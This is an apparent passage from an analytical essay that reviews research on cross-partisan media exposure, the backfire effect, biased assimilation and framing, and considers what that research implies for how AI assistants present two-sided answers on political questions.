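The CNN viewers did not become more entrenched in their views. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* gives some of the differences between them and the group without the offer. The CNN viewers were 6 percentage points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also became more critical of Donald Trump and more aware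 that Fox might hide his mistakes.

The changes were limited. Lempinen reports that views on policing, climate change and race were largely the same in both groups, and that few if any Trump supporters switched to Biden. Trust in Trump fell, but trust in Biden did not rise. Affective polarisation may therefore have fallen mainly because people felt less warmly towards their own side, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Two months later, most of the viewers had returned to Fox and their opinions had largely reverted.

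*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) attributes the changes to learning. Fox and CNN differed in which events they covered, as well as in their opinions about them. For example, Fox gave its viewers almost no information about how American infection rates compared with those elsewhere, so viewers who were paid to switch to CNN met facts they had not had a chance to reject before. The researchers did not pay CNN viewers to watch Fox, so the experiment can't show whether Democrats would have responded the same way.

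### Why the results differ

| Study | Change to what people saw | Policy opinions and beliefs | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 tweets a day from the other side, for a month | Republicans moved 0.12 points to the right, Democrats no clear change | Not reported |
| Levy | About 31 extra posts from opposing outlets in two weeks | No measurable change | Gap between parties 0.58 degrees smaller |
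| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Broockman and Kalla | About 23 hours of CNN in place of Fox | Shifts of 6 to 7 percentage points on some topics CNN covered | Colder towards Trump, no warmer towards Biden |

Levy suggests several reasons why people moved away from the other side in the Twitter experiment but not in the Facebook one. The Twitter users read partisan leaders, who are plausibly more irritating than news reports. The researchers also used payments and weekly quizzes to keep them reading, whereas a conservative who got angry at MSNBC's posts on Facebook could scroll past or unsubscribe. Forced exposure may have its worst effects on people who would never have chosen it.

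In the Fox experiment, Broockman and Kalla also paid participants and quizzed them every week, and nearly all of the participants were Republicans, the group that moved away from the other side in the Twitter experiment. They became more moderate anyway. So neither payment nor being a Republican is enough to produce a backfire, and the most likely explanation left is the kind of material people saw. People can learn about infection rates from a CNN report, but they may learn little from a senator's tweet except that the senator is on the other side.

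*Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) reports two survey experiments in which partisans responded to evidence against their side, but responded less when the setting was hostile.

The amount of exposure also matters, but more exposure doesn't always bring people closer to the other side. A few dozen Facebook posts did not change opinions and 23 hours of television changed some, as one would expect. The Twitter users, however, received several hundred opposing messages, far more than Levy's participants, and the Republicans among them moved further from the opposing view. More exposure probably strengthens whatever effect the material has.

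Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Bail's team asked about general policy positions, and Fox viewers barely moved on several such questions either. In the Fox experiment, the clearest change was on specific matters in the news that month, and in Levy's it was in feelings. A reader who saw only the results on broad policy opinions would conclude that exposure to the other side does nothing or slight harm, and one who saw only the results on feelings would conclude that it does nothing or slight good.

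### From a news feed to an assistant's answer

Unlike a news feed, an assistant answers a question the user asked. This should help, since someone who asks about gun laws is probably more willing to read about them than someone who comes across the topic in a feed. But a person who asks about gun laws hasn't necessarily asked for the other side's case. A supporter of stricter laws who receives a two-sided answer is more like Levy's subscribers, who chose the outlet but not the particular posts, and could skip whatever they disliked.

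A single answer also involves much less exposure than most of these experiments did. It takes a minute or two to read, compared with a month of tweets or television. Even the Fox viewers had mostly returned to their old opinions after two months, so one balanced answer is unlikely to have a lasting effect. Someone who consults an assistant about politics every week is more like the people in the field experiments.

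An assistant also doesn't belong to a party, whereas most of the people whose tweets the bots reposted did. If a chatbot seems neutral, a conservative has less reason to dismiss its argument than the same argument from a Democratic senator. But neutrality may be less useful than it sounds. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment in the UK and the US in which people read counter-arguments written by a language model. Polarisation was lower when the argument appeared to come from a supporter of the reader's own party than when it appeared to come from an opponent or from someone with no party.

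The Fox experiment suggests that what an assistant includes will matter as much as whether it covers both sides. Participants changed their minds about things their usual channel had left out. A two-sided answer that repeats each camp's familiar slogans gives most readers nothing new, and OpenAI's model answer on taxing the wealthy comes close to doing this. The evidence that answer omits would be more likely to be new to readers on either side.

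The biggest difference from the four field experiments is that an assistant can present both sides in one answer. No single message in those experiments did so, so none of them tests this directly. Mutz's finding about like-minded company is a reason to worry, because a two-sided answer also exposes each reader to another statement of her own view.

Suppose a supporter of stricter gun laws has heard nine arguments for them and one against. A two-sided answer that adds one argument on each side raises the opposing share from 10% to about 17%. A counter-argument alone would raise it to about 18%, so including her own side barely weakens the effect. For someone who has heard five arguments on each side, the two-sided answer leaves the balance unchanged. If this balance is what matters, such answers should help most among people who hear least from opponents. But this arithmetic gives both new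 arguments the same weight. If the supporter accepts the one she agrees with and dismisses the other, she has in effect read a one-sided answer in favour of stricter laws.

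## The backfire effect and why it failed to replicate

A backfire effect occurs when an argument or correction makes someone surer of the view it challenges. A supporter of stricter gun laws, for example, would become more convinced of her position after hearing an opposing argument, rather than simply dismissing it and keeping the same view. If this were common, assistants would have a good reason not to offer opposing arguments, since doing so would entrench the people who rarely hear them.

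The Republicans in the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues showed a slight backfire effect, but the idea had become famous well before then because of a much smaller experiment about the Iraq war.

### The Iraq experiment

In *When Corrections Fail*, the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2010) tested whether news reports can correct false political beliefs. In autumn 2005 they gave 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock Associated Press article about a campaign speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Bush cited a risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which could lead readers to think Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

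Some of the students, chosen at random, read a version with a correction, which reported the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had neither stockpiles of these weapons nor a programme to make them when the United States invaded. All the students then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with a statement that Iraq had had both. Of the four kinds of balance, the corrected article is most like a weight-of-evidence answer, because it gives a claim and then the evidence against it.

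On average, the correction had no effect. But Nyhan and Reifler had predicted that its effect would depend on the reader's politics, so they estimated it along a seven-point ideology scale from -3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative). In their model, the correction changes agreement by 0.240 + 0.359 × ideology, so agreement falls by 0.84 points for a very liberal student and rises by 1.32 points for a very conservative one. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the uncorrected article agreed that Iraq had the weapons, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

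The proposed explanation for the backfire effect was that people mentally argue against unwelcome facts. Someone who works hard to think of objections may end up with more reasons for her view than she started with.

The experiment included only 33 conservatives. The published percentages are possible only if 11 or 14 of them read the correction, so the doubling reflects a difference of about four students. The statisticians Sainani and Nuzzo, who reanalysed the original data for their podcast *Normal Curves*, found that much of the effect came from ten students who called themselves "conservative", five in each group. No "very conservative" student read the correction, so the model's figure of 1.32 points for such students is an extrapolation.

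Nyhan and Reifler ran four more experiments in spring 2006, with 197 students from the same university. Only one of them produced a backfire.

| False or unsupported claim | Group expected to resist | Effect of the correction on that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2005) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 32% to 64% |
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2006) | Conservatives | Agreement fell |
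| Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No clear change |
| The US fought in Afghanistan for a gas pipeline | Liberals | No clear change |

They mention the pipeline experiment only in a footnote, which is why some accounts of the paper count four experiments and others five.

The second Iraq experiment fits the theory least well, because the same correction now worked on conservatives. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that the war had become less important to conservatives by then, or that the Bush administration had stopped relying on the weapons to justify it. They also found signs that the correction still failed among the eight conservative students who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, though they acknowledge that this analysis "pushes the data to the limit".

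They also simplified the question in 2006 by removing two details from the 2005 version. The 2005 statement was that Iraq had an active programme and large stockpiles, but that Saddam "was able to hide or destroy these weapons" just before American troops arrived. A supporter of the war could agree with this and still accept that nobody had found any weapons. The 2005 correction also included Saddam's decision to destroy stockpiles in the 1990s, which a hurried reader might have taken as support for the statement.

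### Larger experiments

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for backfire on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 participants. They chose polarised issues on which the theory predicted backfire, and found no correction that caused it. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that the corrections made beliefs significantly more accurate on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

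Iraq was a partial exception. In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, Wood said they could reproduce the backfire with a convoluted survey question about the weapons, but not with a simpler one. This fits the reversal in Nyhan and Reifler's own results. If conservatives had really become surer that Iraq had the weapons, the simpler question should have shown it too.

The effect also failed to reappear for vaccines. In a 2012 national survey, Nyhan and Reifler tested a correction of the myth that the flu vaccine can cause flu. According to Sainani and Nuzzo, corrections in Nyhan and Reifler's vaccine research sometimes lowered hesitant people's intention to get vaccinated, but did not seem to strengthen the false belief. In *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017), Haglin repeated the flu study as part of a larger survey and found no backfire.

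### How a noisy question can look like backfire

Researchers originally saw backfire partly because people do not always give the same answer to the same question.

Suppose a man half-believes a false claim. Depending on his mood and how he reads the question, he rates his belief in it as 2, 4 or 6 on a 0 to 10 scale, with equal probability. Researchers ask him twice, three weeks apart, and tell him nothing in between. In three of the nine equally likely pairs of answers (2 then 4, 2 then 6, and 4 then 6), his rating rises by at least two points. A third of people like him would seem to have moved towards the false claim, though none of them changed their minds.

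If his first answer was 2, the chance of such a rise is two in three, because 2 is unusually low for him and his next answer will probably be closer to his average of 4. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Because of it, the people who seem most sceptical in the first survey are the most likely to seem more convinced in the second.

Now suppose he reads a correction and it works, lowering his real belief by one point, so he answers 1, 3 or 5 in the second survey. His rating will still rise by two points or more one time in nine, when he answers 2 and then 5. A researcher who surveyed only people who had read the correction might conclude that it had backfired on 11% of them, even though it had worked on all of them.

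Real data look much like this. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) had 388 people rate 21 false claims on a 0 to 10 scale and rate them again three weeks later. About half of them read a correction after each of their first ratings. For the average claim, 12.65% of the people who read the correction raised their rating by at least two points, compared with 24.03% of those who read no correction.

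They repeated the experiment with 532 people. In both versions, belief in each of the 21 claims rose no more often after a correction than without one. Part of the rise without a correction may be real, since people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. But the corrected group's later ratings were also well below the uncorrected group's first ratings, which repetition could not have affected.

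Swire-Thompson and colleagues then measured each question's reliability, or how closely the uncorrected group's first and second answers matched. The less reliable a question was, the more often people seemed to backfire on it, with correlations of -0.61 in the first experiment and -0.73 in the second. The importance people gave a claim made no detectable difference, and they were no more likely to backfire on claims they believed strongly. Both results count against the theory that corrections backfire because people defend beliefs they care about.

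Their earlier review of the research supports the same conclusion. Single questions made up only half of the measures they examined but produced 81% of the reported backfires. Averaging the answers to several questions partly cancels out the random errors.

Even a well-written question can get unreliable answers if people have no settled belief to report. Someone who has never thought about whether Marmite contains meat (one of the 21 claims) may more or less guess both times.

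Regression to the mean can't have caused the original Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once. But each group had just five "conservative" students, so a few odd answers, or a few students who already firmly believed Iraq had the weapons, could have produced a large difference between the groups by chance.

### Where backfire might still occur

In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) now considers the effect "extremely rare in practice". He and Reifler later worked with Wood and Porter on an experiment in which correcting one of Donald Trump's claims about crime made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever candidate they supported. Nyhan also objects that many journalists wrote about the 2010 paper as if every correction did harm, when he and Reifler had claimed only that some corrections did so for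 some groups.

Some researchers still defend a narrower version of the backfire effect. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite several who consider it genuine, and don't themselves rule it out when a correction feels acutely threatening or concerns a claim closely tied to someone's identity. Their participants were ordinary online survey-takers, so a committed conspiracy theorist might react differently. Porter suggested to Poynter that the Iraq war may have been unusually capable of producing backfire because it aroused intense feeling for so long.

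In another version of the effect, people may remember a myth because a correction repeated it, but forget that it was false. *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017) reported this effect with vaccine myths, but when Ecker and colleagues repeated the study in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, no correction increased belief in the myths. Researchers also often cite an unpublished 2007 experiment with a flu vaccine leaflet. Sainani and Nuzzo tracked down a draft of that paper and found no significant difference between people who had read the leaflet and those who had not.

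The best remaining argument for backfire is that people react to who is speaking. They take cues from parties and politicians, and the same cue can push the two sides in opposite directions. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. Baxter-King and colleagues (2025) compared endorsements with factual information in ten experiments on Covid-19 with 85,191 respondents. Some endorsements polarised people according to how they felt about the endorser's party, while others did harm overall or had no effect. When information worked, it moved supporters of both parties in the same direction by similar amounts.

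This fits how the Republicans in Bail's study reacted to politicians' tweets. It also matters for how an assistant writes a two-sided answer, because "Democrats argue that waiting periods prevent suicides" contains a party cue that "waiting periods may prevent suicides" leaves out.

### Why false beliefs last anyway

In 2015, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that false beliefs like this can persist even if corrections work, because the corrections wear off and often miss the people who need them, while politicians keep repeating the false claims. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 that share had fallen back to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an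 untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

An assistant could help with the second problem, because it can respond as soon as someone brings up a false claim. It would do little about forgetting, unless the person came back to the subject.

People can also accept a fact without changing their opinion. Nyhan describes people who update their beliefs about what happened but assign blame in a way that suits their politics. A weight-of-evidence answer could therefore lead two people to agree on the effects of a gun law without moving them any closer on whether to pass it.

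### Moving in parallel

The studies that failed to find a backfire effect show that people rarely move away from an argument, but not whether people who disagree move closer together.

In the earlier example, party A's supporters are at 2 and 4 on the gun scale and party B's are at 6 and 8. If all four read the same argument for stricter laws and each moves up by one point, the argument has persuaded everyone and backfired on no one, but the party gap is still 4 and the standard deviation is still 2.24.

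The political scientist Alexander Coppock calls this pattern "persuasion in parallel". His book of that name (Coppock, 2022) argues from a series of randomised experiments that nearly everyone moves a little in the direction of the information they receive, and that backfire is "rare to nonexistent". A 2021 draft of the book lists 23 experiments, on subjects including gun control, immigration and the minimum wage. Typical effects are about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of that remains after ten days.

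In one of these experiments, Coppock and two co-authors had people read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul proposed a flat tax, a single income tax rate for everyone. Online participants who read it were more favourable to the flat tax than those who read nothing, by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and 0.54 points among Democrats. Among policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists, the differences were 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 points for Democrats.

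Coppock treats these effects as similar, and they do show that Democrats did not turn against the flat tax after reading a Republican's argument for it. But in the online sample, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, and they liked the flat tax more to begin with. The article therefore widened the gap between the parties by 0.59 points, from just over one point. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.25 for that increase, so it is probably not due to chance. Among the professionals, the gap grew by 0.23 points, which could easily be due to chance. The article persuaded both sides but increased issue polarisation as measured by the party gap.

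The result can therefore change a lot depending on what the four people read and how strongly each party responds, even if backfire never happens. In the table, each argument moves a reader one point toward the side it supports, unless otherwise stated.

| What the four people read | Positions afterwards | Party gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 2.24 |
| The same argument for stricter laws | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 4 | 2.24 |
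| The same argument, but party B moves two points | 3, 5, 8, 10 | 5 | 2.69 |
| One argument for and one against | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 2.24 |
| Only the argument against their own side's view | 3, 5, 5, 7 | 2 | 1.41 |

Only the counter-arguments in the last row bring the parties' views closer together. The two-sided answer in the row above changes nobody's view, because its two arguments cancel out when readers give them equal weight. Parallel persuasion therefore suggests that assistants could reduce issue polarisation by arguing against the user's view, but it gives no reason to expect two-sided answers to do so.

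Other political scientists raised related doubts in Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*. Mutz asked how opinions that move in parallel could ever reach consensus. Andrew Little pointed out that opinions could drift further apart if the two sides see different information, as they usually do outside experiments. John Sides asked how much of politics consists of arguments without party cues, which Coppock deliberately sets aside. If such arguments are rare, these experiments describe an unusually favourable setting. An AI assistant that explains a policy without mentioning parties might be one of the few sources from which people regularly get such arguments.

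Persuading people can also make them like the persuader less. In a 2019 draft, Coppock imagines a progressive whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner defending a border wall. In this example, which uses invented numbers, her support for other border security measures rises from 20 to 25 out of 100, while her liking for her uncle falls from 90 to 8. An argument could therefore reduce issue polarisation while increasing affective polarisation. If an AI assistant had made the argument, she might direct her irritation at the software or at the people whose case it had made.

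Fear of backfire is therefore a weak reason for an assistant to withhold opposing arguments. A better reason is Anthropic's concern about the influence of a system with so many users. That concern is stronger if backfire is rare, because an assistant's arguments then usually persuade people at least a little.

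## How people weigh arguments for and against

A two-sided answer leaves every reader's opinion unchanged only if readers give both sides equal weight, and psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that they do. Their experiments are the closest precedent for an assistant's two-sided answer because participants received both cases at once. Participants read research summaries or campaign arguments, or watched videos, but none of the experiments used a chatbot.

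### Two readers and two arguments

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how evidence should change a belief. It is simplest when written with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds that the claim is true, and a ratio of 1/2 halves them.

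Suppose a woman and a man ask an AI assistant whether waiting periods for gun purchases reduce suicides. She thinks it 75% likely that they do, which is odds of 3 to 1. He thinks it 25% likely, or 1 to 3. The assistant gives them one argument for the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and one against it, with a ratio of 1/2. Her odds become 3 × 2 × 1/2 = 3, so she stays at 75%, and he likewise stays at 25%.

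Now suppose each of them distrusts the argument against their own view, so it changes their odds by a factor of only 1.25 instead of 2. Her odds become 3 × 2 ÷ 1.25 = 4.8, or about 83%, and he falls to about 17%. The readers end up further apart because the argument for their own view moved each of them more, even though neither argument backfired.

Or suppose each of them already knew the argument for their own side. Hers already contributed to her 75%, so she shouldn't count it again. Only the opposing argument is new to her, and her odds fall to 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, or 60%. He rises to 40%.

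| What the readers do (invented numbers) | Reader at 75% | Reader at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Both arguments are new, and they weigh them equally | 75% | 25% |
| Both are new, and they discount the opposing one | 83% | 17% |
| Only the opposing one is new, and they weigh it fully | 60% | 40% |
| Only the opposing one is new, and they discount it | 71% | 29% |

The readers in the last row are as unfair as those in the second, but they still move closer together. Discounting pushes readers apart only if the argument for their own side contains something they had not already taken into account (in this example, if it still multiplies their odds by more than 1.25).

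The assistant could give each side 100 words in all four cases. The formula therefore predicts that equal length matters much less than which arguments are new to the reader and how fairly she weighs them. Real people may weigh arguments less well than the formula assumes, and in particular may count a familiar argument again each time they hear it.

### The death penalty experiment

The most famous evidence that people weigh arguments unfairly comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student then read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not.

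The students first saw a card with one study's result and rated how it had changed their views, on a scale from -8 to 8. They then read about the study's methods and what critics had said, judged how good and how convincing the study was, explained their judgement in a short essay, and rated the change in their views again. They then repeated this for the other study.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the study favouring their view 3.1 points higher for quality than the study against it. Opponents rated the study favouring their view 1.8 points higher. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence for one's own view as stronger than equally good evidence against it.

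The students also reported that their views had moved apart. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the full results in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, with positive numbers for shifts towards supporting the death penalty.

| What the students had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only: it deters murder | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result only: it does not | -0.7 | -0.9 |
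| Both results added together | +0.6 | -0.5 |
| Details and criticism: it deters murder | +0.8 | -0.9 |
| Details and criticism: it does not | +0.7 | -0.8 |
| Both added together | +1.5 | -1.7 |

The first three rows closely resemble the second case in the Bayesian example. Each result moved both groups in the direction it supported, but each group moved further in response to the result it liked, so the groups' net shifts were in opposite directions.

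After seeing the details and criticism of the studies, supporters of the death penalty reported that the study against it had made them favour it more, and opponents reported that the study for it had made them favour it less. The criticism may have given each side a reason to dismiss the result it disliked. That would be a problem for assistants, because a careful answer usually mentions the weaknesses of the evidence.

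### Reported change and measured change

The researchers chose students with strong views, so the result might not hold for people who are less sure. A bigger problem is that they asked the students how much their attitudes had changed instead of measuring them before and after. Someone who supports the death penalty and has just spent several minutes defending it may answer "more in favour" just to say that she is still in favour.

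In the four studies in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993), participants also showed substantial biased assimilation. On the death penalty, they reported that their views had become more extreme, generally more so if those views were extreme to begin with. But when the researchers compared attitudes before and after, they found no such shift. On affirmative action, participants did not even report a shift.

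Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that real polarisation does happen after people examine mixed evidence, but infrequently. They count a shift from a moderate position to a more extreme one as polarisation, but call a shift from neutral to moderate "articulating a position". Someone who had never thought about waiting periods and mildly favours them after reading both cases has become more extreme by the usual measure, but it would be odd to call her entrenched when she had no view beforehand.

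They also present data suggesting that people's attitudes change because they think about the topic, and that new evidence is not needed. If so, a two-sided answer might have the same effect as a question that makes the user think for ten minutes.

### Readers who know a lot

The best evidence for polarisation with a proper before-and-after measure comes from Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. They suspected that the arguments in earlier experiments were too dull to provoke anyone, so they took theirs from real interest groups and political parties. They also thought that a single survey question detected change poorly, because a person who starts at the end of the scale has no room to become more extreme, so they measured attitudes with six questions.

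The participants were students at Stony Brook University, 126 in one experiment and 136 in another. In one task, each student rated the strength of four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. They were told to be even-handed, and that they would have to explain the controversy to other students afterwards.

Students who knew a lot about politics, or felt strongly about the issue, generally rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent four to seven seconds longer on each opposing argument. In the second experiment, the students wrote down their thoughts, and they wrote many more about the opposing arguments, nearly all of them critical. Students with little knowledge or weak feelings showed little or none of this bias.

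Taber and Lodge then checked whether students' attitudes were more extreme at the end than at the start. Among the most knowledgeable third of students who rated arguments about affirmative action, attitudes became 27% more extreme on average. Students with weak feelings did not polarise, and neither did those who had rated the two sides' arguments fairly.

This is worrying for assistants, because people who ask a chatbot about gun policy may well be the ones who know and care about it. But the evidence has weaknesses. Each of these groups contained only about 40 students, and on gun control, the polarisation in the rating task was significant only at the 10% level. There was also no control group, so the students might have become more extreme just from thinking about the issue, as Kuhn and Lao's results suggest. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation, since it would have made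 their views less extreme.

In another task, the students could choose which arguments to read from a board that showed only who had written each one. The most knowledgeable students took 70–75% of their arguments from groups on their own side. A two-sided answer prevents this selection at first, but the user can then ask for more on only the side they favour.

### Adding a comparison group

Guess and Coppock's main objection to the 1979 study is that it had no control group, because everyone read the same mixed evidence. They therefore repeated the death penalty experiment online with slightly updated materials. As in 1979, they invited only people with clear and consistent views, and 686 took part, according to the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. They randomly assigned each person two studies to read. One group of 118 got one study for and one against, as in the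 original experiment, and another group of 112 got two inconclusive studies.

The 118 people behaved much like the Stanford students. Each side rated the study that supported its view as better, and each reported moving about 3 points further towards that view on the scale from -8 to 8. These two measures alone would have confirmed the 1979 result.

Guess and Coppock also ran an experiment on the minimum wage, in which 1,169 people watched two videos. Most saw one video in favour of a higher minimum wage and one against, while 93 saw two about dull administrative requirements. The table shows the average effect of the mixed material on people who started out on each side, derived from the published estimates. The effect is relative to the dull videos for the minimum wage and to the inconclusive studies for the death penalty.

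| Question | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| What should the minimum wage be? | +$0.49 | +$0.60 |
| Support for raising it (1 to 7) | -0.07 | -0.34 |
| Support for the death penalty (1 to 7) | +0.19 | +0.06 |
| Belief that it reduces crime (1 to 7) | +0.28 | +0.30 |

On every question the two sides moved in the same direction, and all the differences between supporters and opponents could easily be due to chance. So people who said they had moved far apart over the death penalty were not measurably further apart than people who had read two studies with no clear result.

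This is the strongest evidence against the claim that hearing both sides entrenches people, but it can't rule out a small effect. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty were about four points apart, and the estimates are consistent with the mixed evidence widening that gap by up to half a point. The dollar figures also need some caution because some videos mentioned specific wages, which could have pulled everyone's answers towards them.

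One of the four pairings of a video for and a video against showed a sign of polarisation. After watching the two older presenters (apparently Robert Reich, a former US Secretary of Labor, and the economics professor Antony Davies), people's opinions were significantly more spread out. The standard deviation of their preferred minimum wage was $4.28, compared with $2.77 after the dull videos and between $2.94 and $3.32 after the other three pairings.

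Opinions can spread out without anyone moving away from an argument they disliked. This happens if both videos persuade, but some people respond mostly to Reich and others mostly to Davies. A two-sided presentation can therefore increase issue polarisation, measured by the standard deviation, even when supporters and opponents have not clearly moved apart on average.

In their third experiment, on gun control, each of the 2,122 participants saw evidence for one side at most, so it doesn't test two-sided presentation. It took place within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when people might have been especially defensive. Yet among supporters of stricter laws, those who read evidence against such laws were about 7 percentage points less likely to support them than those who read nothing, though opinions on specific gun policies barely changed.

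### When moving apart is reasonable

Some people's views probably move further apart after they read the same evidence, even if this is uncommon. Psychologists have often taken this as proof of bias, but Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue in *Apparent Bias* that it can happen to people who reason perfectly well.

If two people agree about the likelihood ratio, the evidence multiplies both their odds by the same number, so they can't move in opposite directions. If they do move in opposite directions, they must disagree about what the evidence means. That disagreement could come from prejudice or from honest differences over some other question.

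In Benoît and Dubra's example, the other question is why places adopt the death penalty. Suppose they adopt it because murder is getting worse, and the murder rate would have risen in 80% of them without it. A study that finds a rise in only half of them is then evidence for the death penalty. But if they adopt it for unrelated political reasons, and the murder rate would otherwise have risen in only 10% of them, the same study is evidence against it.

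In one worked example, two people both start out thinking it 50% likely that the death penalty deters murder. One thinks there is a 17.1% chance that rising murder explains why places adopt the death penalty, and the other thinks 1.3%. Both then learn of a study of two places, in which murder rose in one and fell in the other. The first person now puts the chance of deterrence at 50.1% and the second at 47.9%. After another study with the same result, they are at 53.0% and 46.2%, though neither has made a mistake.

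A whole population will split like this only if the new evidence resembles what people had already seen. These two people became a believer and a doubter because they interpreted the murder statistics in the first study differently, so another study of the same kind pushes them further apart. A different kind of evidence would raise different questions of interpretation, so some pairs of people would move apart and others closer together, with no overall trend.

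This could explain why Miller and colleagues found self-reported polarisation on the death penalty but not on affirmative action, where they thought participants may have known the arguments less well. Benoît and Dubra admit that nobody designed these experiments to test their theory, so the support is weak. The theory proves only that the ratings can't establish whether the Stanford students were being reasonable.

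Discounting opposing arguments can be sensible. Taber and Lodge, who think the students they studied were biased, concede that an opinion someone has thought about for years may deserve more trust than a claim from a political opponent. They worry about people who interpret every new fact as support for what they already believe, and so can't learn from evidence.

Benoît and Dubra propose giving people information about the question that divides their interpretations. For gun laws, that question might be whether states pass them because gun deaths are already rising. An assistant that gave this information would probably do more good than one that listed two more studies with opposite results. This would move it from a two-sided answer towards a weight-of-evidence answer.

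### Cancelling out or sorting people

Many political arguments remind people of a value that bears on the question, such as liberty or safety, without giving any evidence. Political scientists call this framing. For years they tested one frame at a time and found that people were easily swayed.

In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people, among other things, whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. They presented the question as a matter of free speech, of public order, or of both. People who heard one frame tended to follow it, including some whose values favoured the other side. People who heard both were more likely to take the position that matched their values.

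So the two frames helped people work out which side they were on, rather than simply cancelling out. Suppose the four people in the earlier gun example, at 2, 4, 6 and 8, read an appeal to safety and an appeal to self-defence. Nobody would move if the appeals cancelled out, but if each person moved towards the side that fit their values, the four might end up at 1, 3, 7 and 9, and the party gap would grow from 4 to 6.

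Whether that is a bad outcome depends on the purpose of balance. OpenAI intends it to protect users' autonomy, and by that standard an answer succeeds if it helps people find the position that fits their values. Someone who wants assistants to bring people's opinions together would consider the same answer a failure.

*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) reports on studies of competing frames with adults and college students, covering the management of urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. It found that the strength of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, and that competition changed the influence of frames without removing it. An assistant that pairs a strong argument with a weak one therefore hasn't given a usefully balanced answer, even if both get the same space.

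### Mentioning the other side and refuting it

Advertisers and campaigners want to know whether mentioning the other side's case makes their own messages more persuasive. Reviews of research on this question by Mike Allen (1991) and Daniel O'Keefe (1999) both found that two-sided messages are, on average, more persuasive than one-sided messages if they refute the objections they raise, and less persuasive if they don't.

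These studies measured whether people moved towards the conclusion the message argued for. A two-sided answer from an assistant isn't supposed to argue for a conclusion, so the companies presumably want the loss of persuasiveness that comes from leaving objections unanswered.

The finding about refutation is more troubling. Suppose an assistant gives the case for stricter gun laws, then the case against, and then explains why the case against is weaker than it looks. A grader who checked only whether the answer mentioned opposing views would pass it. Yet if the reviews' conclusion carries over to chatbots, this answer would persuade people more than an openly one-sided essay. The GPT-5.5 answers that considered right-leaning arguments properly but still favoured the left may have been of this kind. On a question of fact, the refutation may be correct, and leaving it out would then mislead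 people, but on a question of values, including it would steer them towards one side.

### Length, fairness and novelty

Several of these experiments test parts of the prediction that equal length matters less than novelty and fair weighing. The evidence on length is fairly good. Taber and Lodge matched the two sides' arguments in length and reading difficulty, and students in earlier tests had rated the arguments equally strong on average, yet knowledgeable students still favoured their own side. Chong and Druckman's result on repetition also supports the claim about length.

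In the most useful test of fair weighing, *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible when judging the death penalty studies. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have made the same judgement if the same study had come out the other way. The second instruction reduced bias more than the first. Taber and Lodge likewise failed to get even-handed ratings by asking for them. People may sincerely try to be fair without noticing that they are applying two standards, and the second instruction gives them a way to check. An assistant could easily add such a question to a two-sided answer, although a user who only wanted to know about gun laws might find it patronising.

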